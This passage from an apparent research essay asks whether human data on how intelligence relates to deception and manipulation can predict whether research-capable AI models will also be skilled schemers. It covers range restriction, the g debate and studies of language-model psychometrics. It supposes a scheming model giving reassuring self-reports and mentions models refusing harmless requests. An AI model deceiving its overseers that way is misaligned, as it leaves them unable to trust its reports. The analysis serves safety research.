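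The standard correction hardly helps here. It raises the 0.05 in the last row only to 0.07, while the true figure is 0.50. Sackett and colleagues found the same problem in the records of 1,787 medical and dental students in Belgium. Admission depended on an entrance exam that combined a cognitive ability test, a science knowledge test and two other parts, and about 30 per cent of candidates passed. Among those admitted, cognitive ability and science knowledge correlated at only 0.13. The standard correction raised this to 0.16, but a correction based on the combined score, which had determined admission, raised it to 0.46. A university that looked only at its own students might have concluded that the cognitive test was useless, because its scores had a slight negative correlation with grades in science courses, −0.07. Correcting for selection on the combined score changed that to 0.16.

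These distortions are often milder in practice. When Sackett and colleagues reanalysed research on job interviews and mental ability, the average correlation between the two was 0.19 in the 40 studies where employers had not selected people on both, and 0.13 in the 22 where they had or might have.

### Eminent scientists

Stories about brilliant scientists who are hopeless at office politics are nearly always about people with successful careers. If either brilliance or political skill can lead to a successful career, these stories would be common even if the two abilities were unrelated.

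If 100 of 1,000 scientists are brilliant, 100 are skilled politicians, and the two qualities are unrelated, 10 scientists will have both. If either quality is enough to make a scientist eminent and nothing else is, 190 will be eminent, of whom 90 are only brilliant, 90 are only good at politics, and 10 are both. Among these 190, 90 of the 100 brilliant scientists lack political skill, while all 90 who aren't brilliant have it, so the correlation between the two qualities is −0.9.

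Yet in this example, one in ten brilliant scientists has political skill, the same proportion as in the whole profession. They look politically inept only when compared with eminent colleagues who owe their positions to political skill.

Real careers also depend on luck, health and a good supervisor, which weaken the effect as D does in the table. Brilliance probably counts for more than politics in most sciences, which weakens it too. But even if brilliance had three times the weight of political skill, two abilities that are unrelated in the population would still correlate at about −0.52 in the top 10 per cent. If a scientist instead needs at least a certain amount of both, abilities that are unrelated in the population remain unrelated among the successful. Nobody knows which rule is closest to the truth, and it probably varies by field and period. Nobody can correct the anecdotes as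 Sackett and colleagues corrected the Belgian scores, because there are no scores for the scientists or for the people whose careers failed. The anecdotes are therefore almost no evidence about how the two abilities are related in people generally.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Range restriction alone lowers correlations equally at both ends of the scale, so the bottom 10 per cent on a test would show the same fall as the top 10 per cent. But *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) recounts that Charles Spearman, who proposed g, found stronger correlations between mental tests among children with special educational needs than among other children. Spearman's law of diminishing returns is the generalisation that mental abilities correlate less strongly among more able people. If it holds, an optimist might expect abilities to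 correlate even less strongly in AI systems more able than any person.

Much of the evidence comes from splitting a sample into high and low scorers. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) describes data from 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers split the children by verbal reasoning and analysed their scores on seven other tests. The first principal component accounted for 43.6 per cent of the variation among the low scorers and 36.2 per cent among the high scorers. Splitting the children by numerical or spatial ability gave similar gaps.

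Larger reviews mostly agree. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, pooled 408 studies spanning 100 years and found that average correlations fall as ability rises. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a systematic review covering 264,300 people, also found mainly supportive results in children and adults. Newer methods estimate how the influence of g changes along the whole scale, without splitting the sample. Breit, Brunner and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan*, using 4,129 Germans' scores on the widely used Wechsler intelligence tests. The influence of g was weaker at higher ability in every age group, and the effect was particularly large in young adults.

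The effect is often small, however. Bardach and colleagues analysed up to seven rounds of tests taken by 17,979 American children between kindergarten and fifth grade. For each test they estimated an ordinary loading on g and a second number, which is negative if each step up in g adds less to the score than the step before. Of the 34 second numbers, 26 were negative, two were positive and six were not clearly different from zero. The most negative was −0.164, while the ordinary loadings ran from 0.44 to 0.89. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, found a difference in the expected direction in British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10, but it was statistically significant only at age 7, and mainly in girls.

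Critics argue that the pattern may come from the tests. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, simulated scores without building in the law. When the scores had a longer tail at the top, as they might on a test with too many hard questions, the split-sample method still produced the pattern. A longer tail at the bottom produced the reverse pattern. The skew needed was small enough that most researchers would ignore it.

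Illness or low motivation could have a similar effect. A child with a fever will do badly on every test that day, and a few such children can strengthen the correlations between tests among low scorers. Sorjonen and Melin simulated this by lowering each person's scores by the same proportion on every test, with most people losing little and a few losing a lot. The simulated data met all three of the newer criteria for the law in 81 per cent of runs.

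In *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) tried to tell true cases of Spearman's law of diminishing returns (SLODR) from false ones. They created one dataset in which the law held and two in which it did not, and compared them with real scores from military recruits. A modern method that lets the influence of g vary could not clearly distinguish the true case from the false ones. They also note that only a little over half the studies in Blum and Holling's meta-analysis directly confirmed the law.

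Mental abilities are probably somewhat less correlated among able people, but how much less is uncertain. The tests in these studies also measure abilities such as vocabulary, memory and spatial reasoning, not skill at deceiving people. If the law is real, it is also a problem for the standard correction, because the relation between abilities changes with ability level, and a sample of very able people will give too low an estimate of the correlation for everyone else.

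### Samples that are too wide

A sample can also vary more than the population of interest, which inflates the correlation. The same formula applies with $k$ greater than 1. Suppose a researcher tests only the top and bottom 10 per cent of people on reasoning. Their combined standard deviation is about 1.8 times the population's, so a population correlation of 0.3 will appear as 0.49. Mixing age groups is a more common cause, since ten-year-olds are better than five-year-olds at both long division and lying. Comparing AI models released in different years can inflate correlations similarly.

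Correcting for range restriction therefore doesn't recover a single true correlation, because the correlation depends on the range of systems considered. A developer deciding whether to let research-capable models do safety work may be choosing among models with similar research skill. For that decision, a correlation across all systems, from weakest to strongest, would exaggerate how well research skill predicts scheming skill.

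### Beyond the human range

At best, a correction for range restriction recovers the correlation in a wider human population. It provides no information about abilities that do not vary among people, and it assumes that the same linear relationship holds wherever it is applied. Researchers can test that assumption within the human range by recruiting more people, but they cannot do so above that range.

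Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.17 between reasoning and spoken lying in 400 Polish adults. Extrapolated linearly, that correlation implies that a system six standard deviations above the human average in reasoning would be only about one standard deviation above average at lying (6 × 0.17). But the best reasoner among 400 people would typically be about three standard deviations above average, so half of that extrapolation lies beyond the data.

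Suppose the true relation bends slightly, so that the prediction is $0.17x + 0.01x^3$. At two standard deviations, the bend adds 0.08 to the predicted lying skill, and an experimenter would need more than 10,000 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. At six, the bend adds 2.16, which raises the prediction to more than three standard deviations above average. If the relation bent equally far the other way, the prediction at six would be about one standard deviation below average. A researcher could not distinguish these cases using the Polish data.

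The IQ scale also becomes doubtful for a system that outperforms everyone, because IQ scores depend on a person's position relative to other people and the system has no such position. Stretching the scale beyond the human range would change the predictions for that system without contradicting any human result.

An AI's combination of abilities can also fall outside the human range even when it doesn't exceed people at anything. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.8, and a model is two standard deviations above average in one and two below in the other. Many people have one of these scores, but if the scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in eight billion would have a gap that large in that direction. No study contains people near this profile, so no correction can estimate what else tends to go with it. Such mismatches are a practical concern for current AI. Hendrycks and colleagues,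 for example, report a jagged profile for GPT-5.

### Human correlations as a starting estimate

A forecaster who accepts all this might reply that a well-corrected human correlation is better than nothing. People are the only other systems known to do research and to deceive one another, so they are a reasonable starting point for someone with no data on models. Because human mental abilities consistently correlate above zero, it would be odd to treat every correlation from −1 to 1 as equally likely.

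Estimating from human data is reasonable when researchers know how their sample was selected and have measured skill at both tasks. It is more reasonable for models whose abilities fall within the human range, in combinations that people also show, than for models far above that range. The estimate should concern a similar question, such as whether models that rank higher at research also tend to rank higher at deception. It is a poor guide to whether developers could train one skill without the other. For research and scheming, the human data meet these conditions only in part, because the experiments on lying tested brief lies told to strangers and did not measure research skill.

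Evidence from models should also quickly outweigh the estimate. Suppose a forecaster starts with a human correlation of 0.3 but, because models may differ from people, gives it a 95 per cent range of −0.44 to 0.80. Under Fisher's transformation, the usual method for combining correlations, this starting estimate has about as much weight as results from nine independent models. With results from 30 models, the human figure would make up less than a fifth of the combined estimate.

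## Shared human biology and what trained models have instead

A liar has to track both what happened and what the listener believes happened. Nearly all adults can do this, although most three-year-olds fail simple tests of it. Researchers use the same ability when they work out why another team misread its results, or what a sceptical reviewer will object to. Research and lying therefore probably share an important mental ability, but it could have no effect on the correlation between the two skills because nearly everyone has it.

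### What does not vary cannot covary

Let $M$ be a person's capacity to represent other people's beliefs, and suppose that their research score $x$ and their lying score $y$ both depend on it:

$$x = 4M + u \qquad\qquad y = 6M + v$$

Here $u$ and $v$ stand for everything else that affects each score. They are unrelated to $M$ and to each other, and each has a standard deviation of 10. The two scores have only $M$ in common, so their covariance is

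$$\mathrm{cov}(x,y) = 4 \times 6 \times \mathrm{var}(M) = 24\,\mathrm{var}(M)$$

If $M$ is 10 for everyone, it adds 40 points to every research score and 60 to every lying score, and anyone who lost the capacity would lose all of those points. But the variance of $M$ is zero, so the covariance and correlation between the two scores are also zero. Small changes in how much $M$ varies change the correlation considerably.

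| How $M$ varies across people | Correlation between research and lying |
|---|---|
| Everyone has 10 | 0.00 |
| One person in 100 has 0, everyone else has 10 | 0.19 |
| Average of 10, standard deviation of 1 | 0.19 |
| Average of 10, standard deviation of 2 | 0.48 |

Research and lying depend on $M$ to the same degree in every row. A correlation of 0.19 is close to the 0.17 that Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues found between reasoning and spoken lying in Polish adults. Such a correlation could come from small differences between people in something essential to both skills, or from large differences in something that matters only a little to either. It could also come from a few people who lack the capacity entirely, in which case it would disappear in a study that did not recruit them.

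So a weak or even zero correlation between research and manipulation is compatible with a great deal of shared machinery. The most important mechanisms may be the hardest to detect through correlations. According to Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, evolutionary psychologists have tended to assume that natural selection reduces variation in any trait that matters for survival and reproduction, and that the remaining differences between people are random noise. If they are right, correlations will mostly reflect mechanisms that people could do without, or could at least get by with a worse version of. Adults do differ in how well they judge other people's beliefs, so this capacity probably contributes something to the correlation. But its contribution depends on how much people differ in it, which doesn't measure how much lying or research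 requires it.

### The dispute over whether g is a mechanism

Psychologists argued publicly over Satoshi Kanazawa's claim that g, the general factor of intelligence, is an evolved mechanism. Many evolutionary psychologists think the mind consists of specialised mechanisms, each of which evolved to solve a problem our ancestors met repeatedly, such as learning a language or noticing cheats. A general factor is hard to reconcile with this view. Kanazawa's 2004 paper, *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation*, proposed that g is itself a specialised mechanism, one for solving new problems. His examples include a bush fire started by lightning, a drought that kills the usual food plants, and a flash flood that cuts someone off from their group. On this theory, g matters so much today because nearly everything around us except other people is new in evolutionary terms.

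Kanazawa's theory predicts that g will be completely independent of the other evolved mechanisms. Intelligent people should be better at new problems but no better at old ones, such as finding a mate. His example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who told the interviewer Larry King, largely in jest, that women puzzled him most. Kanazawa thought Hawking would have no particular advantage at finding a mate over King, who had only a high school education and had had six wives. The example fits the stereotype of the brilliant but awkward scientist. If research consists of new problems and manipulating people is an old one, the theory implies that the two skills should be unrelated.

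Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, suggested that general intelligence emerges when many specialised mechanisms work together. Kanazawa reasoned that if they were right, people with high IQs would also be better at spotting cheats and inferring other people's intentions.

Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) used the Wason selection task to test how people reason about cheats. A person sees four cards and a rule of the form "if P, then Q", and must choose which cards to turn over to check whether any of them breaks the rule. Most people do badly when the rule concerns arbitrary letters and numbers, but much better when it concerns a social agreement, such as a minimum drinking age. Cosmides attributes the improvement to a mechanism for detecting cheats.

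In the experiment, 112 people solved 70 such problems. On average they were faster and more accurate when the rules concerned social exchange or taking precautions than when the rules were arbitrary. But people who were accurate on one kind of problem also tended to be accurate on the others. A single factor summarised accuracy on all of them, and that factor correlated with g, although the speed of correct answers was unrelated to g. This is evidence against Kanazawa's prediction of complete independence, but it does not refute the idea of a cheat-detection mechanism. A mechanism that worked equally well in everyone would raise the average score on social problems without affecting the correlations.

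Borsboom and Dolan, in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (2006), made the more basic objection that even if people had a mechanism for solving new problems, it would not be g. The general factor is a variable on which each person has a position, as in a ranking, and not a mechanism that every normal person has, like the heart. They call it a category mistake to say that a variable exists inside the people who have values on it. They quote the psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading proponent of g, who wrote that nobody could have discovered g by studying one person.

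Differences in birth weight, for example, may cause differences in health, athletic ability and chances of survival. If nobody could weigh babies, a statistician might still infer a hidden common factor from those outcomes, using the same method that yields g from test scores. The inference would be correct, because the factor is real and has effects, but the factor is not an organ that keeps people healthy.

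Borsboom and Dolan also describe how Kanazawa could repair his theory. He could claim that people differ in g because their mechanism for solving new problems differs in efficiency. In the same way, people with better eyes have better visual acuity, even though acuity is not an eye. The repaired theory would avoid the category mistake, but it would need evidence that g reflects differences in one mechanism rather than several.

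In *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research* (2010), Kanazawa suggested that general intelligence (g) could be both an evolved adaptation and a trait on which people differ. He compared it to walking on two legs, which all healthy humans can do although some run faster than others. In *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggested* (2011), Penke, Borsboom and colleagues replied that running speed also depends on the heart, the lungs and motivation to train, so it doesn't measure a single adaptation. They also cited evidence that people who do equally well on intelligence tests seem to use their brains differently, and that the rare mutations affecting g probably differ from person to person. Two people could thus have the same g score for different reasons. They accept that a single mechanism is possible, but they think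 the biological evidence counts against it.

Someone who says that a model will be good at scheming because it has a lot of g makes the same category mistake, treating g as a component that engineers could install. The comparison with human g can suggest that research and scheming share some process, but researchers would have to name that process and then find it in the model.

### Machiavellian intelligence

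A theory about human evolution seems to support a much closer link between intellect and scheming. In a 1976 essay, *The Social Function of Intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that monkeys and apes are cleverer than they need to be for practical problems such as finding food. He thought the hard problems come from living among other clever animals, who compete, form alliances and respond to each other's actions. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in a 1988 collection, *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which gave the hypothesis its name. They also gathered observations of primates deceiving each other. In one, a young baboon watched an adult dig up a root, then screamed as though she had attacked him. His mother chased the adult away, and he ate the root.

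The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is about why a species became intelligent. It is unrelated to the questionnaire trait called Machiavellianism, on which people differ. If the hypothesis is true, scientific ability is partly a by-product of mechanisms that evolved for outwitting others, and research and manipulation rely on many of the same mechanisms. But the whole species would have these mechanisms, so the hypothesis does not imply that the most intelligent people are the best manipulators, and the near-zero correlations between intelligence and Machiavellianism are not evidence against it.

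The hypothesis that primates became clever by competing with each other is also weak evidence about AI, because it concerns a particular history. A language model can learn to write code without outwitting anybody. Developers could create something closer to the primates' situation by training models to negotiate or compete against other models. A model that became good at research through that kind of training would be more worrying than one that learned by proving theorems. The difference would lie in the training tasks, which people can inspect.

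Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed research on other animals and favoured another social explanation of intelligence, a cultural one in which animals build their skills during development partly by learning from others. They distinguish specialised abilities that develop automatically and have a fixed content from those that start as general learning and become automatic with practice, as reading does in people. An adult's skill can therefore look like a separate unit even though the person acquired it by the same learning process as many other skills.

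Burkart and colleagues explain that modular systems appeal to evolutionary theorists because parts can change, or even disappear, without affecting how the whole works. That is close to what it means for two skills to be separable. But if practice can make a skill modular, calling an adult's skill "modular" does not show that it developed independently. The skill may have come from general learning and no longer depend on anything else learned that way.

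Burkart and colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, partly because animals' scores on different tasks reportedly correlate positively, as people's do. They accept that researchers must validate a general factor found in such correlations before treating it as general intelligence, and note that researchers have done much more of this work with rodents than with primates or birds. Arden and Zietsch (2017) object in the title of their commentary on the article, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and also raise concerns about ranking species by cognitive ability and about what general intelligence means.

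If some mice in a colony are ill, performance on almost any two tasks will be positively correlated, because the healthy mice do better at both, even if each task uses a different part of the brain. The case for g in humans does not rest only on such correlations, since g also predicts school achievement, job performance and even health. This is good evidence that g is useful for prediction, but it does not identify what causes the correlations.

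### Why abilities go together in people, and why they might in models

Some mental processes that people use for many tasks are plausible causes of the positive manifold. One candidate is working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds. Burkart and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.72 between working memory and g. Everybody has working memory, but its capacity differs from person to person, so it can produce correlations that a mechanism identical in everyone could not.

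Borsboom and Dolan mention brain volume, neural plasticity and the speed at which nerves conduct signals, any of which could affect performance on many tests. They also describe the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller's theory that intelligence, facial symmetry and bodily strength all reflect a person's general biological fitness. If Miller is right, intelligence and strength will correlate even though people don't use strength to reason. Borsboom and Dolan do not endorse this theory and think there is too little evidence to choose between the explanations.

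The table sets some likely causes in people beside things that could have a similar effect in models.

| System | Cause | How it could make research skill and skill at deception rise together |
|---|---|---|
| People | Genes with many effects | A gene variant affects cells throughout the brain |
| People | Health | An illness in childhood impairs learning of every kind |
| People | Nutrition | A lack of iodine or iron slows brain development |
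| People | Schooling | A good school teaches both science and persuasive argument |
| Models | Shared training text | The same collection includes research papers, fraud cases and novels |
| Models | One network | The same weights, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, serve both skills |
| Models | One optimiser | A training step on research problems also changes weights used for deception |
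| Models | A developer's priorities | A company trains for long, careful planning, which helps with both |

Nothing in the upper half of the table has an exact counterpart in the lower half. Models do not get sick or go hungry, so if the human correlations came mainly from health and nutrition, we would have no reason to expect them in models. If they came mainly from a process that both skills require, such as holding several facts in mind, something similar might well appear in a model, because the tasks would require it there too. Nobody knows how much each cause contributes, so anyone who extends the positive manifold to AI is assuming that an unidentified cause will also operate in machines.

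Developers also have more control over what shapes a model's abilities than parents have over what shapes a child's. Parents cannot feed a child in a way that improves only arithmetic, but a developer can add more research papers to the training text and remove descriptions of fraud, or reward a model for finding bugs and penalise it for misleading users. Such choices may fail, but they give developers some means of improving technical skill without equally improving skill at deception, and parents have no comparable means of separating a child's abilities.

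Training one network with one optimiser does not necessarily make all its skills improve together. The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of training examples to reduce its errors. An adjustment that helps with research problems might increase the model's ability to deceive, leave it unchanged or reduce it. A small network has limited capacity, so heavy training on one skill could displace part of another. Because skills share a network, training one is likely to affect others, but whether it helps or harms them depends on what the skills have in common and what else the model is learning.

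The arithmetic of $M$ also applies to models. Most of today's language models are similar networks that learn to predict text from heavily overlapping training data. Anything they all have equally cannot contribute to a correlation across models. So even if research skill and scheming skill were uncorrelated in a group of such models, both could still depend on the same essential parts in each model.

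### Models that describe themselves

The strongest reply is that language models learn from human writing, which records how human qualities go together. Even without genes or childhoods, a model that learned to reproduce this writing might acquire the same pattern. Human correlations would then be informative about AI, whatever caused them in humans.

Researchers have tested part of this idea by giving language models psychological questionnaires. If models inherited the structure of human personality, answers that correlate in people should also correlate in models.

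When models answer for themselves, the structure looks quite unlike the human one. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics such as personality, empathy, values and well-being. They calculated one score per questionnaire for each model, and a single principal component, which they call the Pinocchio dimension, accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation in those scores. Models at one end were readier to agree with statements about inner experiences, such as bodily sensations and grief, while models at the other end leaned towards answers that make a good impression.

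That percentage falls within the 40 to 60 per cent that Krakauer gives as typical for human test batteries. But these questionnaires did not test ability, and the component seems mainly to reflect how models present themselves. A large first component can therefore appear in a population of models for reasons unrelated to general mental capacity, so a forecaster cannot infer from the percentage alone that models have a general factor like the human one.

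Plisiecki and colleagues guess that the component comes from post-training, the stage at which a company shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Companies may train models both to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. If so, a developer's priorities have made models' answers on many topics vary together, in a pattern that the researchers would not expect from people. They acknowledge that models from the same company can score very differently, which weakens the guess. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on the component and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all 50 models. Their interpretation of the component is also partial, because six properties of the statements, as rated by people, explained only 22.1 per cent of the variation in how strongly each statement related to it.

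The questions in human questionnaires might be the wrong ones for models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five consistent factors, which did not match the Big Five, the main dimensions of human personality.

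Contreras then compared the models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. He collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People could see differences between the models. On guardedness, the trait they rated most consistently, the correlation was −0.14. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the raters found it much more guarded than average. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

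These results are a reason not to use questionnaires to find out whether a model is inclined to scheme. Questionnaires are even less useful for finding out whether it is able to. A model's answers about its own caution are poor evidence of how cautiously it behaves. Answers about honesty may be no better, and a skilled schemer would have a reason to give reassuring ones. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes more basic problems. Some models agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts, and changing the option labels in a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences.

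### Models that answer for people

Asking models to answer as people would is a fairer test of what they learn from human text, and the evidence from such tests is mixed. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), five language models generated answers to a questionnaire about how students manage their own learning. The researchers then checked whether the factors found in real students fitted the generated answers. On the comparative fit index, one of several measures they used, 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The five models scored between 0.71 and 0.83.

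*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) describes a similar test on generative agents, simulated people whose behaviour comes from a language model. The agents' personalities had some structure, but it did not broadly match the human one. The questionnaire measures six dimensions of personality in humans. The six-factor solution for the agents recovered only two of them, which resembled extraversion and agreeableness. A seven-factor solution recovered two more, along with a dimension that is not among the human six, ranging from bold and adventurous to soft-spoken and leisurely.

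Two papers from 2026 found a much closer match. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports on models that answered a Big Five questionnaire as stand-ins for people. Their answers grouped the statements as human answers do. For instance, "Is talkative" went with "Is reserved" once the second was reverse-scored. These groupings were almost perfectly stable when the researchers resampled the data.

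*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence that models pick up human trait structure. The researchers had 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires on personality, empathy, mood, loneliness and related topics. They gave 14 versions of the Llama and Qwen models one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked each model to predict that student's answers to the other six. They repeated this for every student and every questionnaire. They could then compare the correlations among the students' real answers with those implied by the models' predictions.

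Larger models reproduced the pattern of human correlations more closely, but they also exaggerated it. Hsu and colleagues measured the exaggeration with the slope of a line relating the models' correlations to the human ones. A slope of 1 means that differences between correlations are as large in the models as in humans, and a slope of 1.5 means they are 50% larger. The slope was 0.52 for a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters and 1.53 for one with 14 billion.

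Random error in the students' answers explains only part of the exaggeration. After Hsu and colleagues corrected for it, the slopes for the models with at least 7 billion parameters were still between 1.19 and 1.39. These models may exaggerate because they have learned something like a stereotype, in which lonely people are more consistently unhappy than real lonely people are.

Hsu and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. For each of 16 traits, they took the difference between a model's activity when it was playing someone with a high score and when it was playing someone with a low score, and called this the trait's "direction". They then checked whether traits that correlate in people have similar directions in the model. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to follow instructions, the match with the human pattern was 0.66, where 1 is perfect. In the version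 without that training it was 0.13, although that version's predictions also exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28. So two models can give broadly similar answers while their measured internal organisation differs. Hsu and colleagues do not claim that the models use these directions to make their predictions.

### Knowing how people vary

None of this shows that a model's own abilities are organised like human ones. Hsu and colleagues calculated their correlations across 272 students, and for any given set of correlations the same model made every prediction, with the same weights. The model's representation of each student varied, but its abilities to write code and to deceive did not, so those abilities could not have produced the correlations.

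An actuary may know how smoking, income and life expectancy are related in a population, but a client could not use that knowledge to guess the actuary's own health. Similarly, a model can learn from human text that people who feel at peace tend to be less lonely, or that scientists in novels tend to be bad at office politics. It could have this knowledge about people whether its own skills at research and scheming were tightly linked or almost independent. The questionnaires that Hsu and colleagues used covered feelings and traits, and did not test research or deception even in the students.

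A model also may not inherit human correlations between abilities just by learning from human text. Suppose a collection of text has only two writers, a brilliant chemist who lies clumsily and a brilliant liar who knows no chemistry. Their skills at chemistry and lying have a correlation of −1, but a model trained to predict both writers' text will make fewer errors if it learns chemistry from one and lying from the other, so it can end up with both skills. Now suppose instead that one writer is good at both and the other at neither, which makes the correlation 1. If the collection includes the skilled writer's chemistry notes but not their lies, the model will have much more opportunity to learn chemistry than lying. In both cases, the model's skills depend on what the text contains, how much of it there is and what the training rewards.

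Human trait structure could still affect how a model performs when it plays a character. A model asked to play a shy mathematician might lie badly because its training text suggests that shy mathematicians do. If large models exaggerate the links between human traits, they may also exaggerate this one. An evaluator could then mistake the character's clumsiness for the model's. The same model might lie much better when asked to play a confidence trickster who is good at mathematics.

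## Different mechanisms that produce the same correlations

Suppose researchers measured skill at research and skill at deception well in a large, varied group of people, and found that the two correlate at 0.5. They would still not know whether anyone could improve one skill without improving the other. Several quite different mental mechanisms would produce the same correlation, and they differ in what happens to one skill when the other changes.

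Psychologists have worked out many of the possible mechanisms while debating why scores on different cognitive tests correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. The oldest explanation is a common cause, which Charles Spearman described as mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that many small, unrelated causes could produce the same correlations. One newer theory attributes them to abilities that help each other grow, and another to a few attention processes that most tests require.

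### Four ways to reach 0.5

The simplest mechanism is a common cause that affects both skills. For example, each skill might equal 0.71 times the cause plus something specific to that skill, with the cause and both skills measured on scales with a standard deviation of 1. Each skill then has a loading of 0.71 on the cause, and the correlation between the skills is the product of the two loadings, 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. Arthur Jensen thought the cause might be the speed of mental operations.

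Thomson instead imagined a large pool of independent elements, which he called bonds. A bond could be an inherited trait, a piece of information or a habit of thought. Each test draws on part of the pool, and two tests correlate to the extent that they draw on the same bonds. Suppose there are 100 bonds, all equally important, and each test uses a random half. Test A uses 50, test B uses 50, and about 25 will be in both. The correlation is 25/√(50 × 50), or 0.5. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, a critical history of the dispute, gives the general formula for tests that use proportions $p_A$ and $p_B$ of $N$ bonds:

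$$r = \frac{p_A p_B N}{\sqrt{p_A N \times p_B N}} = \sqrt{p_A p_B}$$

A dozen such tests would probably have no bond common to all of them, yet every pair would correlate at about 0.5.

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed a third explanation, which they call mutualism. A better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make the child's memory more efficient. They adapted equations that ecologists use for species that affect each other's growth. Each ability has its own limit, $K$, and grows beyond it with help from the others. If two skills help each other to a degree $m$, growth stops when

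$$x_1 = K_1 + m x_2 \qquad\qquad x_2 = K_2 + m x_1$$

Solving the two equations together gives

$$x_1 = \frac{K_1 + mK_2}{1 - m^2} \qquad\qquad x_2 = \frac{K_2 + mK_1}{1 - m^2}$$

so each skill ends up depending on both limits. If the limits are unrelated across people and vary equally, the covariance of the skills is proportional to $2m$ and the variance of each is proportional to $1 + m^2$. The correlation is therefore

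$$r = \frac{2m}{1 + m^2}$$

which is 0.5 when $m$ is about 0.27. Nothing in this model corresponds to g. One person may do well on many tests because of an unusually high limit for memory, and another because of a high limit for language.

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, suggest that most mental tests require some of the same executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Each test also requires more specialised processes, such as verbal or spatial ones. Being good at the specialised part cannot make up for failing the executive part, so the chance of solving a problem is the product of the chances of managing each. Someone who manages the verbal part of a problem 90 per cent of the time but the executive part only 50 per cent of the time will solve 45 per cent of such problems.

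This mechanism can also produce a correlation of 0.5. Suppose people's chances of managing the verbal, spatial and executive parts of problems are uncorrelated, each with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Success rates on verbal and spatial problems then correlate at about 0.5. If the executive average falls to 0.5 with the same spread, the correlation rises to 0.65, because the executive part causes more of the failures on both kinds of problem. If the executive average is 0.9 instead, the correlation falls to 0.37. Kovacs and Conway explain Spearman's law of diminishing returns this way.

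A single correlation can have several explanations, and even a larger table of correlations may not be enough to tell which is right. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities. In one version, the limits on the abilities correlated at 0.5 and the abilities did not help each other, which amounts to a common cause. In the other, the limits were unrelated and each ability helped every other one slightly ($m$ = 0.05). Both versions produced correlations of about 0.5, and a model with one general factor fitted both. Kovacs and Conway also simulated scores from their own theory, which has no single general ability, and found that a model with a general factor fitted them.

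Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived Thomson's theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) describes it as statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's theory, although the two imply very different things about the brain.

Correlations can rule out some possibilities. According to van der Maas and colleagues, if abilities formed a circle in which each helped only its neighbours, no factor model would be equivalent. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a notebook entry, discusses a possible geometric test. A model with only a few factors confines people's expected scores to a flat surface, like a sheet of paper in a room, while Thomson's model with more abilities than tests does not. However, real scores include random error, so they would not lie exactly on the surface even if the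 factor model were true.

### Changing one skill

Changing the system has different effects under each explanation. In the common-cause model, lowering the cause by one standard deviation lowers both skills by 0.71 standard deviations. In Thomson's model, deleting the 25 bonds that only test A uses removes half of A's bonds and leaves B with all 50. In the mutual model, if both limits are 1, each skill settles at 1/(1 − 0.27), or about 1.37. If skill A is held at zero, skill B gets no help from it and settles at 1.

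The effect of a change depends on its location as well as the mechanism, because most of these systems can be changed in more than one place. In the common-cause model, half the variance in each skill comes from a factor specific to that skill, and damage to that factor would not affect the other skill. Deleting the bonds that both tests use would harm performance on both equally.

| Mechanism | Change | Effect on A | Effect on B |
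|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Lower the cause by 1 standard deviation | Falls by 0.71 | Falls by 0.71 |
| Common cause | Damage only what is specific to A | Falls | None |
| Sampling | Delete the 25 bonds only A uses | 50 bonds to 25 | None |
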